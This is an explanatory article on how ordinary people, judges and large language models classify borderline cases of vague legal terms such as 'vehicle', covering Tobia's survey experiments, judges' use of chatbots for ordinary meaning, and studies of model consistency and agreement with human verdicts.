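# How people and language models classify borderline cases of vague legal and moral concepts

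## Open texture, vagueness and how verdicts are collected

Law, morality and everyday talk rely on words such as "vehicle", "harm", "consent", "cause" and "reasonable". These words have clear cases, such as a car for "vehicle" and breaking someone's arm for "harm". They also have borderline cases, which a competent speaker who knows the facts can neither clearly include nor clearly exclude. It is unclear, for example, whether an elevator is a vehicle or whether an insult harms the person who hears it. Often someone has to decide anyway, because a fine or a prison sentence depends on the answer.

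Judges, juries and officials have long given these answers. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, now give some of them too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that in 2023 had to keep books depicting "sex acts" out of its libraries and used ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue so that staff didn't have to review each book. Online platforms use models to label posts as "hate speech". AI companies train models on written principles full of words like "biased" and "legitimate". Researchers can test whether models draw the line where people do, because philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars have spent decades collecting people's verdicts on doubtful cases.

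### The park rule and the giant cat

The standard example comes from a work of legal philosophy, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. He argued that general words can communicate only if they have standard instances that nobody doubts, which he called the core of settled meaning. The core is surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. For example, a toy automobile has the wheels and shape of an automobile but doesn't carry people.

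Deduction stops working in the penumbra. The argument "The rule forbids vehicles; this is a vehicle; so the rule forbids this" needs its middle step, and neither the rule nor the facts supply it, so someone has to decide. Hart thought that some idea of what the law ought to be makes one decision better than another. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart's opponent in the debate, Lon Fuller, held that the language of a rule could never by itself determine any legal outcome, even in Hart's core. Both men relied on their own sense of the cases. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia has since asked samples of ordinary people about lists of possible vehicles.

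Hart's doubtful items were all familiar things in 1958, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had written in 1945 about things nobody has met yet. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) draws on him to define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, something that looks like a cat later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way English speakers have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because they have never needed to decide.

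Such cases sometimes become real. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn on the word "mother", which was definite enough until technology allowed one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. It is then fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann for failing to separate what a word means from what its users can know. Many philosophers also exempt words for natural kinds, such as "gold", from his account because they think science will eventually find the true boundary. That exemption doesn't help much with words like "vehicle" and "consent", whose boundaries science will not discover.

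### Three kinds of unclarity in one word

"Harmful" shows how ambiguity, vagueness and open texture differ. The word is ambiguous because it has several meanings from which the reader has to pick. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. Even if the reader settles on emotional harm, the word is still vague, because it is unclear how much distress is enough, and for how long. Like "tall", it lacks a sharp boundary within a single meaning. Open texture concerns cases that nobody foresaw when the word took on its present use. Suppose a man makes a realistic synthetic video of a colleague, keeps it on a private drive and shows it to nobody. Past use of the word may not settle whether he has harmed the colleague, and if it does not, the case shows the word's open texture.

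It matters whether a term is ambiguous, vague or open-textured because the remedies differ. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which sense she meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, she cannot do the same for vagueness, because nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. A legislature can impose that cut-off, but it then draws a line that ordinary usage lacks. Waismann thought more accurate rules like this could remedy vagueness, but that no set of rules could remedy open texture. In a survey, two people who disagree about whether an insult is harmful may have different senses of "harmful" in mind, and a researcher who doesn't specify the sense will count that as disagreement about the case.

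A simple model relates vagueness to the share of "yes" answers. Suppose people call a man tall when his height exceeds some threshold, and the threshold varies in a bell curve around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, values from an illustration in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Then 16% of answers will be "yes" for a man of 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm, 84% at 185 cm and 98% at 190 cm. The share climbs smoothly, with no point at which the borderline region starts. This fits the fact that "borderline" itself seems to have borderline cases.

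The 50% at 180 cm could come from between-person disagreement, where each person has a firm threshold but the thresholds differ, or from within-person inconsistency, where the same person might answer differently next week. Asking each person only once doesn't distinguish the two. Real borderline cases show both. McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1978 that people disagreed with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and were also inconsistent in their own answers.

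### How a vignette study works

Experimental jurisprudence is the field that studies such verdicts on legal concepts. It applies empirical methods, mostly borrowed from psychology, to questions that legal philosophers used to answer from their own intuitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), most practitioners treat lay views as evidence about concepts that law and ordinary speech appear to share, and do not think that the law should simply adopt those views.

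Lay usage has a more direct role in American courts, where judges often interpret a legal text by its "ordinary meaning", roughly what its words mean to ordinary speakers. In *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, Mouritsen reports that he searched for the phrase in May 2021 and found it in about 223,000 cases. He also found that the courts have no agreed definition of it.

Researchers usually collect verdicts with vignettes, which are short written cases followed by a question. One study described a verbal agreement to buy a used car. In one version, the seller has the car cleaned and takes down the "For Sale" sign after the agreement. In the other, the seller does neither, because the car was already clean and parked indoors. Each participant read one version, chosen at random, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the version they read. A difference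 in their answers beyond what chance would produce therefore comes from the version. Participants were more reluctant to back out when the seller had gotten the car cleaned for them.

The answer format also affects what a study can measure. In a consent study by Sommers, a doctor lies to a patient about whether his insurance covers an operation, and the patient agrees to it. When asked whether the patient had consented, 66% of participants said yes, but this percentage doesn't show how sure they were. A rating scale, say from 1 to 7, also records how firmly people hold their view, though its average can mislead. A mean of 4 may come from many undecided people or from two groups at opposite ends of the scale.

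Researchers must also choose whether each participant judges one version of a case or several, and the choice can change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* describes a study by Kneer and Machery (2019) of moral luck, the tendency to judge people by outcomes they did not control. In the classic example, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a pedestrian. Participants who read about only a lucky or only an unlucky agent judged the unlucky one more harshly, especially on punishment. Among participants who read both stories, the effect was small. Seeing both presumably showed them what was being varied, and many then decided that it should not count. Neither design gives the "true" verdict, because people judge in both ways outside the lab, as when a juror sees one defendant or someone drafting a rule compares many cases.

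Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, contrast these studies with a philosopher asking a lecture room for a show of hands. In the studies, participants answer separately, and researchers increasingly register their predictions before seeing the data. Samples have also grown, so early findings in the field deserve more caution than recent ones.

### Getting a verdict from a model

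Asking a model once and recording its answer is unreliable, because most models choose their words partly at random, and the same question may get "yes" now and "no" a minute later. Small changes of wording can also flip the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested models on two-choice questions about ordinary meaning, compares some of them to stopped clocks because they gave nearly every scenario the same verdict.

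Researchers can account for randomness in a model's answers by asking the same question repeatedly. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering, to 26 models and 500 people. They asked each model each question twenty times, and the model had no memory of its earlier answers. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. If a model is evenly split on a yes/no question, its share of yes answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

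They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 1. To see why this matters, consider how a model picks a word. It gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a researcher ignores all words except "yes" and "no", and d is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", then at temperature T

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

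With d = 1, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Close to temperature 0, it always answers "yes". So the 73% depends on both the model and the temperature the researcher chose.

If a developer gives access to these probabilities, researchers can read them instead of sampling. This works best when the model answers at once. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final word mostly reflects a conclusion it has already reached, and researchers need repeated runs to measure how often its reasoning reaches the opposite verdict.

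When a model answers "yes" in sixty of a hundred samples, the split comes from one program rather than from people with different lives and opinions. Persona prompting is meant to add that variety by telling the model to answer as a described person. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) used it to repeat an experiment on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Seven models answered as 99 personas in each of two conditions, and each persona judged four accidents, which gave 5,544 responses. Every accident came in a fresh session, which kept the answers independent but also ruled out the order effects that human participants show when they judge several cases in a row.

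### What counts as a match

Researchers who report that a model "agrees with people" may mean that it reaches the same majority verdicts, that its answers correlate with people's across cases, or that it gives the same distribution of answers. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Take three invented cases under Hart's park rule, with invented percentages of "yes, that is a vehicle":

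| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moped | 90 | 100 | 40 | 85 |
| Electric scooter | 55 | 100 | 25 | 45 |
| Pram | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Majority verdicts matched | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average gap (percentage points) | | 25 | 30 | 5 |

Model A matches the human majority on every case but doesn't reproduce the disagreement. People are almost evenly split on the scooter, while the model's answers are unanimous. Model B has a perfect correlation with the human percentages, but correlation measures only whether the percentages rise and fall together in proportion. The model would still allow the moped into the park, against the human majority. Model C comes closest to the human percentages but disagrees with the majority on the scooter.

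That last miss should not count for much. If 55% of all people would call the scooter a vehicle, about one in seven surveys of 100 people will find only a minority saying so, so a second group of humans could easily fail the same test. Majority verdicts are least stable on borderline cases. They can also be a poor test of whether a model distinguishes between cases, because a model that always answers "yes" will score well if most items are clear vehicles.

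For yes/no questions, the percentage who answer yes gives the whole distribution. Numerical answers also require a measure of spread. Suppose a third of people think a landlord should give 12 hours' notice, a third 24 and a third 48, while a model always answers 24. Both medians are 24, but the average distance from the median is 12 hours for the people and zero for the model. Patel and colleagues tested for such differences in spread, and also for the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares, which is one third in this example. In their data, the models' central answers broadly tracked people's, but the models' answers varied less on most questions.

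## What people count as a "vehicle"

People agree that a car is a vehicle, and most would say the same of a bicycle, but they disagree about a canoe. Psychologists began to study these differences in the 1970s, when Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it has more of the features that people associate with birds. Tobia recounts in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) that people are also quicker to classify a robin as a bird than a penguin, and that when asked to name a pet, they say "dog" more often than "kangaroo".

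The psychologist James Hampton used this idea to explain yes/no verdicts. In his model, people add up points for the features an item shares with their idea of the category and say "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Suppose Ann gives 5 points for carrying people, 2 for steering, 1 for wheels and 2 for an engine, while Ben gives 3, 2, 2 and 3. Both require 6 points for a vehicle. A car scores 10 with each of them, and a bicycle scores 8 with Ann and 7 with Ben, so both count as vehicles. A canoe, which has neither wheels nor an engine, gets 7 points from Ann and 5 from Ben, so she calls it a vehicle and he doesn't. In this model, verdicts split on moderately typical items because their totals fall near the threshold, where small differences in how people weigh features can change the answer.

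Typicality can't be the whole explanation, though. Penguins are odd birds, yet people who know anything about birds count them as birds without hesitation.

### Tobia's experiments

Tobia wanted to know whether dictionaries and corpora, which American judges use to find a word's ordinary meaning, lead to the same answers that ordinary people give. A corpus is a large, searchable collection of texts that shows how often people use a word and which words appear near it.

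In Tobia's first experiment, 206 online participants said whether each of ten items was a vehicle. One group relied on their own understanding of the word. A second group saw a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something" or "an agent of transmission". A third saw about fifty words that often occur near "vehicle" in news texts, such as "electric" and "motor", and nine snippets of sentences containing it. For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", and asked questions like "Is a car an ailac?", because participants could otherwise have ignored the material and answered from their knowledge of English.

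He then repeated the experiment with 25 items, testing 201 laypeople, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 96 of the roughly 700 US judges he had invited. The new items included a canoe, a skateboard, a zip line, a pair of crutches and a baby carrier worn on the shoulder.

Among judges who used their own judgment, all said a bus is a vehicle, about 83% said a horse-drawn carriage is, and 8% said a pair of crutches is. Judges, law students and laypeople each split roughly 50–50 on the canoe, and every group also disagreed substantially about the skateboard. Some of the dissent on easy items probably comes from carelessness, since about 5% of the laypeople denied that "a vehicle" is a vehicle.

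Tobia was struck by how similar the three groups were. The judges were slightly more inclusive, with odds of a "yes" about 1.5 times those of laypeople across the three conditions. But he had only about 32 judges per condition, so a 50% result for them has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A large gap between judges and laypeople on the canoe is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a moderate one.

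The dictionary definition and the corpus material changed the verdicts much more than legal training did. Only 68% of judges given the corpus material classified a bus as a vehicle, 25% a horse-drawn carriage, and 19% an airplane, although most judges using their own judgment said an airplane was a vehicle. Judges given the dictionary definition erred in the other direction, by including too much. Nearly all of them classified the canoe as a vehicle, most the baby carrier, and 32% the crutches.

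To summarize these departures, Tobia had to decide when an item falls within the ordinary meaning, and he tried several cutoffs. With a 50% cutoff, an item counts as a vehicle if more than half of the people using their own judgment say it is one, and anyone using a tool who disagrees with that verdict makes an error. The 32% of judges who rejected the bus on the basis of the corpus therefore made an error. He also calculated the gap between the percentage of "yes" answers with a tool and without it. The averages below are in percent for the errors and percentage points for the gaps.

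| | Dictionary: error at 50% cutoff | Dictionary: error at 90% cutoff | Dictionary: gap | Corpus: error at 50% cutoff | Corpus: error at 90% cutoff | Corpus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 29.9 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 30.3 | 20.5 | 22.4 |
| Law students | 28.6 | 46.0 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| Laypeople | 33.8 | 49.9 | 21.7 | 32.5 | 18.4 | 24.1 |
| Laypeople, ten words | 34.2 | 41.3 | 18.4 | 41.9 | 39.5 | 25.1 |

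The last row comes from another experiment, in which 2,835 people judged 25 items for each of ten words, including "weapon", "labor", "furniture" and "vehicle". Tobia used a different dictionary and corpus in this experiment, and the results from both again differed from people's own judgments.

The error rates overstate how much the tools mislead people. If 51% of people call a canoe a vehicle, the other 49% make an "error" by this measure, even though they used no tool. The gaps don't have this problem, and at 17 to 25 points they are still considerable. The table also shows that the cutoff affects which tool looks worse. Among judges, the two tools have about the same error rate at a 50% cutoff, but at 90% the dictionary's is more than twice the corpus's. A strict cutoff leaves only the clearest vehicles in the category, and people with corpus material tend to pick those.

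### Why the two tools err in opposite directions

Lexicographers have only a line or two to cover every acceptable use of a word, so they usually write a broad definition. Defining "vehicle" as "a means of carrying or transporting something", for example, includes a baby carrier as well as a truck. Judges seem to be aware of this. Tobia searched US Supreme Court opinions for sentences containing "dictionary" together with "broad" or "narrow", and 32 of the 40 hits were for "broad".

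A corpus shows what people write about, and journalists write about cars far more than horse-drawn carriages. When they write about an airplane, they can just call it an airplane. The word "vehicle" therefore appears mostly around cars, and a reader who has only those sentences will think of a vehicle as something like a car. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for inferring that a use is not part of a word's ordinary meaning because it is missing from the corpus.

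He tested this explanation by asking 82 other people how far they agreed that each of the original ten items was a "prototypical" vehicle and that it was "technically" a vehicle. The corpus verdicts correlated more strongly with the prototypical ratings (0.93) than with the technical ones (0.72), while the dictionary verdicts correlated more strongly with the technical ratings (0.95) than with the prototypical ones (0.58). The verdicts of people using their own judgment correlated at 0.99 with the technical ratings and 0.72 with the prototypical ones. So people seem to treat airplanes rather like penguins, as poor examples that still belong to the category. The experiment can't show whether this also holds for the canoe, because it used only ten items, most of them clear vehicles.

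### The defenders' replies

Tobia had modeled his corpus material on the work of Thomas Lee, then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Stephen Mouritsen, who had promoted corpus searches in legal interpretation. Lee and Mouritsen argue in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that he tested a poor imitation of their method. They had read a hundred example sentences for "vehicle", while his participants got nine. They also first list the word's possible senses and then check how often each occurs, which nobody can do with "ailac".

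This objection has some force. The invented word lets Tobia isolate what the corpus material contributes, but a real judge knows English and would be unlikely to conclude from a search that buses aren't vehicles. Tobia says his error rates apply to someone who relies on the tool alone, and aren't estimates of how often courts make mistakes.

Lee and Mouritsen also deny committing the Nonappearance Fallacy. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they reported that they rarely found "vehicle" used for a bicycle and never for an airplane, and they asked whether a use can be ordinary if it is possible but unattested. They regard that as a question for legal theorists, who have to decide whether "ordinary" means permissible, common, most frequent or typical. This makes the method harder to refute, but a judge can't decide how to treat the airplane from a corpus search alone.

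Lee and Mouritsen point out that Tobia gave his "vehicle" participants only broad definitions, though dictionaries also list narrow ones, such as "automobile". They still don't think dictionaries can settle cases, because a judge who finds both definitions has to choose between them.

Their more basic complaint is that Tobia treats people's own verdicts as the truth against which to measure everything else. They argue that answering a survey is an artificial task and that people's reports about language often fail to match how they use it. A corpus contains language that people produced outside a study, which is a real advantage for studying usage. But a judge deciding whether a canoe is a vehicle is also doing an artificial task, one much closer to answering the survey question than to writing a news story.

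They add that because Tobia never told participants which standard of "ordinary" to apply, nobody can know what a "yes" meant. But the 0.99 correlation suggests that, at least for the easier items, most participants asked themselves whether the word could properly apply.

### When the word stands in a law

A court also faces a slightly different question from "Is a canoe a vehicle?" Lee and Mouritsen note that "vehicle" may have a different scope in a registration law, an insurance policy and a ban on vehicles in the park. Tobia accepts that wording matters too. He suggests that a rule against "any and all vehicles" plausibly covers bicycles, while a rule against "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" more plausibly covers only things that resemble cars and trucks.

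In 2023, Brandon Waldon and colleagues included this context in a survey with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. According to *Prompting from the bench*, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States read part of a policy and a description of a loss, then decided whether the policy covered it. In one scenario, a man's policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident damages the GPS device he had in the car. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". The third option is useful for borderline cases because it separates people who disagree with each other from people who are undecided. Waldon and other researchers have since used the answers to test language models.

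Lee and Mouritsen warn that the more context a survey provides, the less certain it is that the answers are about language. Many participants hold insurance policies themselves, they argue, and some will side with the policyholder against the company whatever they think the words mean. Lee and Mouritsen believe careful survey design might deal with this problem.

Legal context can also change whether people read a word in its everyday or its technical sense. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) found, in five studies with 4,365 participants, that laypeople regularly take terms in a law to have technical legal meanings. Words such as "intent", "reasonable" and "tribunal" have both an everyday and a legal sense, and readers consider both the kind of word and whether it appears in a law. They also defer to legal experts on what such terms mean.

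This is awkward for textualists, the judges and scholars who hold that courts should follow what a law's text communicates to the public. Many of them presume that the public reads laws in everyday language. If Tobia and colleagues are right, textualists will sometimes have to give a word its legal meaning to match how ordinary readers understand it. Supreme Court justices already disagree about when to choose a technical meaning over the ordinary one. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), Justice Barrett's majority opinion treated "access" to a computer as a technical term, while Justice Thomas's dissent applied the ordinary meaning and reached the opposite result.

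### A poll of 100 ordinary speakers

Judges mostly rely on their own sense of what a word means, which is a poor guide to how other people understand it. In 2008, Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson published a study of false consensus bias in contract interpretation. People with this bias overestimate how many others share their view. For example, if the public is evenly split on whether a canoe is a vehicle, people on each side might believe that 70% of the public agrees with them. Tobia concludes that a judge who feels certain about a word can't tell by introspection whether the case is easy or she is only assuming that everyone reads the word her way.

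The question in *Facebook v. Duguid* was which verbs a phrase modified in a law's definition of automatic dialing equipment. During oral argument in 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts said that the most useful way to settle such questions would probably be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary" speakers of English.

Such a poll would work well for a bus, but court cases rarely depend on whether a bus is a vehicle. Suppose a city fines a woman for taking a canoe into a park that bans vehicles, and 60% of people polled call a canoe a vehicle. With 100 respondents, the margin of error puts the true share between about 50% and 70%, so the poll barely establishes a majority. A poll of 1,000 would narrow the range to 57–63%, which is enough to establish that most people call a canoe a vehicle.

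A poll like this would not settle whether the canoe is a vehicle, because the judge also needs to know how large a majority makes a meaning ordinary. The canoe is a vehicle at a 50% cutoff but not at 75%. Some scholars have proposed 60% or 67%, and a poll could find a result between the two. Tobia declines to choose a cutoff, and more polling could not supply one.

The right cutoff probably depends on what is at stake. One reason to use ordinary meaning is to give people fair warning of what the law forbids, and in this example two people in five would have read the ban as allowing the canoe. American courts also have a rule of lenity, which Mouritsen describes as resolving ambiguity in a criminal statute in favor of the milder punishment. Under that rule, a 60–40 split might well be a reason to acquit the canoeist. *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning* (Basile, 2024) distinguishes a text's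 ordinary meaning from its plain, or clear, meaning, and the majority reading here could be ordinary without being plain.

In *What Is Original Public Meaning?* (2024), McGinnis and Rappaport argue that a text's public meaning is not the same as its lay meaning. If they are right, laypeople may be the wrong people to survey, at least about legal terms. Researchers also can't poll the public of 1789 about the Constitution. In *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022), Grove notes that many textualists see interpretation as mainly a normative task, so a survey can't simply check whether they got the right answer.

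Even so, a judge could learn from a poll that competent speakers are divided, which she can't learn from her own intuition or a dictionary. Some of that division may come from people who would answer differently next week. Either way, she couldn't honestly write that the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" decides whether the canoe is allowed, and would have to give another reason for her decision.

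## Language models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Courts rarely commission a survey of a thousand people over a single word because it takes time and money, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds and costs almost nothing. In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, proposed in a published opinion that judges consult chatbots about ordinary meaning, and he reported the results of trying it himself.

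### Landscaping, restraint and a dog in a hot car

In the case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a landscaping company had dug a pit and built a retaining wall to set a trampoline into a family's backyard, according to the bar journal Colorado Lawyer (2026). A child was hurt on the trampoline, and the family sued. The landscaper's insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful, so he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word and whether it included installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT said that it did. The answer did not affect the outcome, because the court ruled against the landscaper on the ground that he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment.

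Newsom tried again that September in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. It is unclear whether a robber can do that without touching the person. Newsom asked three chatbots about the phrase, ten times each, and found that the answers differed in wording but had a common core.

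In 2025 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a parked car on a hot day. The majority thought the evidence insufficient. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows a hot car is dangerous for a dog, and used ChatGPT to check that belief. Newsom had used chatbots to find out what people mean by a word, whereas Deahl wanted to know what people believe about dogs and cars. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

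Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret the law, according to Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*

### Why a chatbot might know

Newsom reasoned that models are trained on vast amounts of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, so their predictions should reflect everyday usage. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had made a similar argument about contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They added that the method needn't be perfectly accurate, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. By the time of *Deleon*, Newsom was recommending chatbots only as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

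Another argument for using language models is that they are cheap. Most clients can't afford a survey or a corpus expert, but any lawyer can query a chatbot, as Engel and McAdams (2024) point out in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*. Critics object that nobody outside OpenAI can see how ChatGPT arrives at an answer. Engel and McAdams reply that dictionary editors don't explain how they settled on a definition either. That is true, but unlike a chatbot, a dictionary gives every reader the same definition.

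Waldon and colleagues dispute the inference that a chatbot's statements about a word's meaning reflect ordinary usage because of the text it was trained on. That text includes much writing about words, such as dictionary entries, textbooks and forum discussions. When a judge asks what "landscaping" means, the chatbot probably imitates this material. *Prompting from the bench* describes such answers as drawing on what people say about language rather than how they use it. If this is right, a chatbot is more like a dictionary than a corpus, and Tobia found that people who rely on a dictionary definition apply the word to too many things. Nobody knows yet how far it is right. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a research agenda on how models handle talk about language, leaves to future work the question of how well models' explicit statements match the patterns they have implicitly learned.

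### Matching the vehicle survey

A chatbot's answers would be useful if they matched people's, wherever they came from. Engel and McAdams tested this by comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with Tobia's large survey, which included 25 possible vehicles. They chose this model even though the generally more accurate GPT-4 was available, because they wanted a spread of answers to represent a population and feared that a better model would leave out the minority answer. If 51% of people call a bicycle a vehicle and 49% do not, a model built to give the best answer may output "yes" every time. They set the temperature to 1 and asked every question 100 times.

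They began with Tobia's question, whether the item is a vehicle. The model gave the same answer all 100 times for 14 of the 25 items. It also classified a wheelchair, a toy car and a drone as vehicles fairly consistently, while people were much more hesitant. Asking it to define "vehicle" before classifying the item didn't help. Next they told the model that 2,835 participants had answered the question and asked what percentage had said yes, but this helped little. The results came much closer to the survey only when they replaced the percentage with seven options, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all".

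GPT-3.5 could approximate the survey, but Engel and McAdams found the prompt that worked best by trying four and comparing the results with the survey. A judge can't make that comparison for a word that nobody has surveyed, and the prompt that worked for "vehicle" may not work for "landscaping". The successful prompt also has the model predict a survey result instead of classifying the item, so its 100 replies are predictions about the public rather than stand-ins for 100 members of it. A more accurate model should predict better, which removes the original reason for preferring GPT-3.5.

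Kruse went back to imitating individuals, using a newer model, GPT-4o, to simulate 2,835 respondents, the same number as in Tobia's survey. The simulated and human results did not differ significantly (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p = 0.915).

### What p = 0.915 means

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two sets of numbers. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source. A high p-value means the data are compatible with a common source. It does not show that there is one, because a test with little data will rarely detect even a large difference.

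The p-value of 0.915 suggests that this test had little data. The test gives that value, to three decimals, when it compares two sets of 25 numbers and the largest gap is 4 in 25, so Kruse probably compared 25 human percentages, one for each item, with the model's 25. With sets that small, the gap has to reach 10 in 25 before p falls below 0.05. Simulating thousands of respondents makes each percentage more precise but doesn't increase the number of percentages compared.

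Such a comparison also ignores which percentage belongs to which item. Suppose 90% of people say a bus is a vehicle, 50% say a canoe is, and 10% say a pair of crutches is, while a model gives 10%, 50% and 90% for the same items. Both sets contain the same three numbers, so the gap is zero and p is 1, although the model has swapped the percentages for buses and crutches. GPT-4o presumably did much better than that, but the p-value can't show it, whereas an item-by-item comparison could.

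To support a claim that people and a model apply a term equally often, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points, and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. This takes many answers, because even if 50 of 100 people and 50 of 100 model runs call a canoe a vehicle, the true shares could still differ by up to about 14 points in either direction.

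A statistically significant difference can be small. Patel and colleagues found significant shifts between models and people on 19 of their 25 questions about reasonable quantities. Only four of these shifts were extreme, meaning that a randomly chosen model answer fell on the same side of a randomly chosen person's answer at least 80% of the time.

Even in a well-designed test on "vehicle", a model might reproduce survey answers from its training data. Tobia published his results in 2020, so the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o may well have included them. Law professors also use the example often. A database search by Engel and McAdams for "vehicle", "park" and "Hart" close together returned 294 articles. Their own prompt gave the exact number of Tobia's participants, which might help a model reproduce the study's results. A cleaner test would use a new survey, on a less famous word,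 conducted after the model's training had ended.

### Nine ways to ask about one claim

*Prompting from the bench* used the 138 insurance scenarios from Waldon's 2023 survey. It covered 15 models: GPT-4 and 14 models that anyone can download, from the small GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Each model received every scenario in nine wordings. The plainest was a question about whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others put "no" before "yes", changed "covered" to "*not* covered", replaced the question with a statement to agree or disagree with, or offered options A and B. Because the policy and the facts stayed the same, a reliable model should have given the same verdict all nine times.

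That happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 138, in which a given number of wordings produced the model's majority verdict.

| | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 50 | 83 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

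The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the better models look worse than they were. On average, a little over seven of GPT-4's nine answers agreed. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which is a hard question for people too. The study had no human answers to the nine wordings for comparison. Answers to the plain question differed from a model's majority verdict in 9% of cases, compared with 61% when the model was asked whether it disagreed that the person was covered.

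Simpler questions also produced inconsistent answers. After the researchers set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five produced the same verdict in only a third of cases. When they asked the instruction-tuned Llama 70B whether it agreed that someone was *not* covered, rather than that he was, its share of "covered" verdicts shifted by 46 percentage points.

Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases of their contract disputes. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of the same five disputes and found that the models' answers depended heavily on the phrasing. Some paraphrases changed the wording considerably, so part of the variation may be a sensible response to a different question. That explanation is less plausible for the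 nine fixed wordings.

### How close GPT-4 came to people

Consistent answers are of little use if they are consistently wrong, so *Prompting from the bench* also compared the models with Waldon's participants. For each scenario, the researchers subtracted the probability of "not covered" from that of "covered". This gives a score, Δ, between −1 and 1. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the share of people who said "covered". For GPT-4 and the plain question, the line is approximately

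share of people = 0.565 + 0.26 × Δ.

Its R² was 0.60, so the line accounts for 60% of the variation in the human shares. The only other model above 0.5 was the instruction-tuned Llama 70B. No model could have got a perfect score, because only about 30 people judged each scenario, which makes the human shares imprecise.

The line also shows that some people disagreed with GPT-4 even when it was completely certain. It predicts that a little over 80% of people agreed when GPT-4 was completely certain that someone was covered, and that about 30% still said he was covered when GPT-4 was completely certain that he was not.

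Using the line to pick a verdict matches the human majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is a generous estimate because the researchers set the cutoff at a score of −0.25, instead of zero, using human answers that a judge with only a chatbot wouldn't have.

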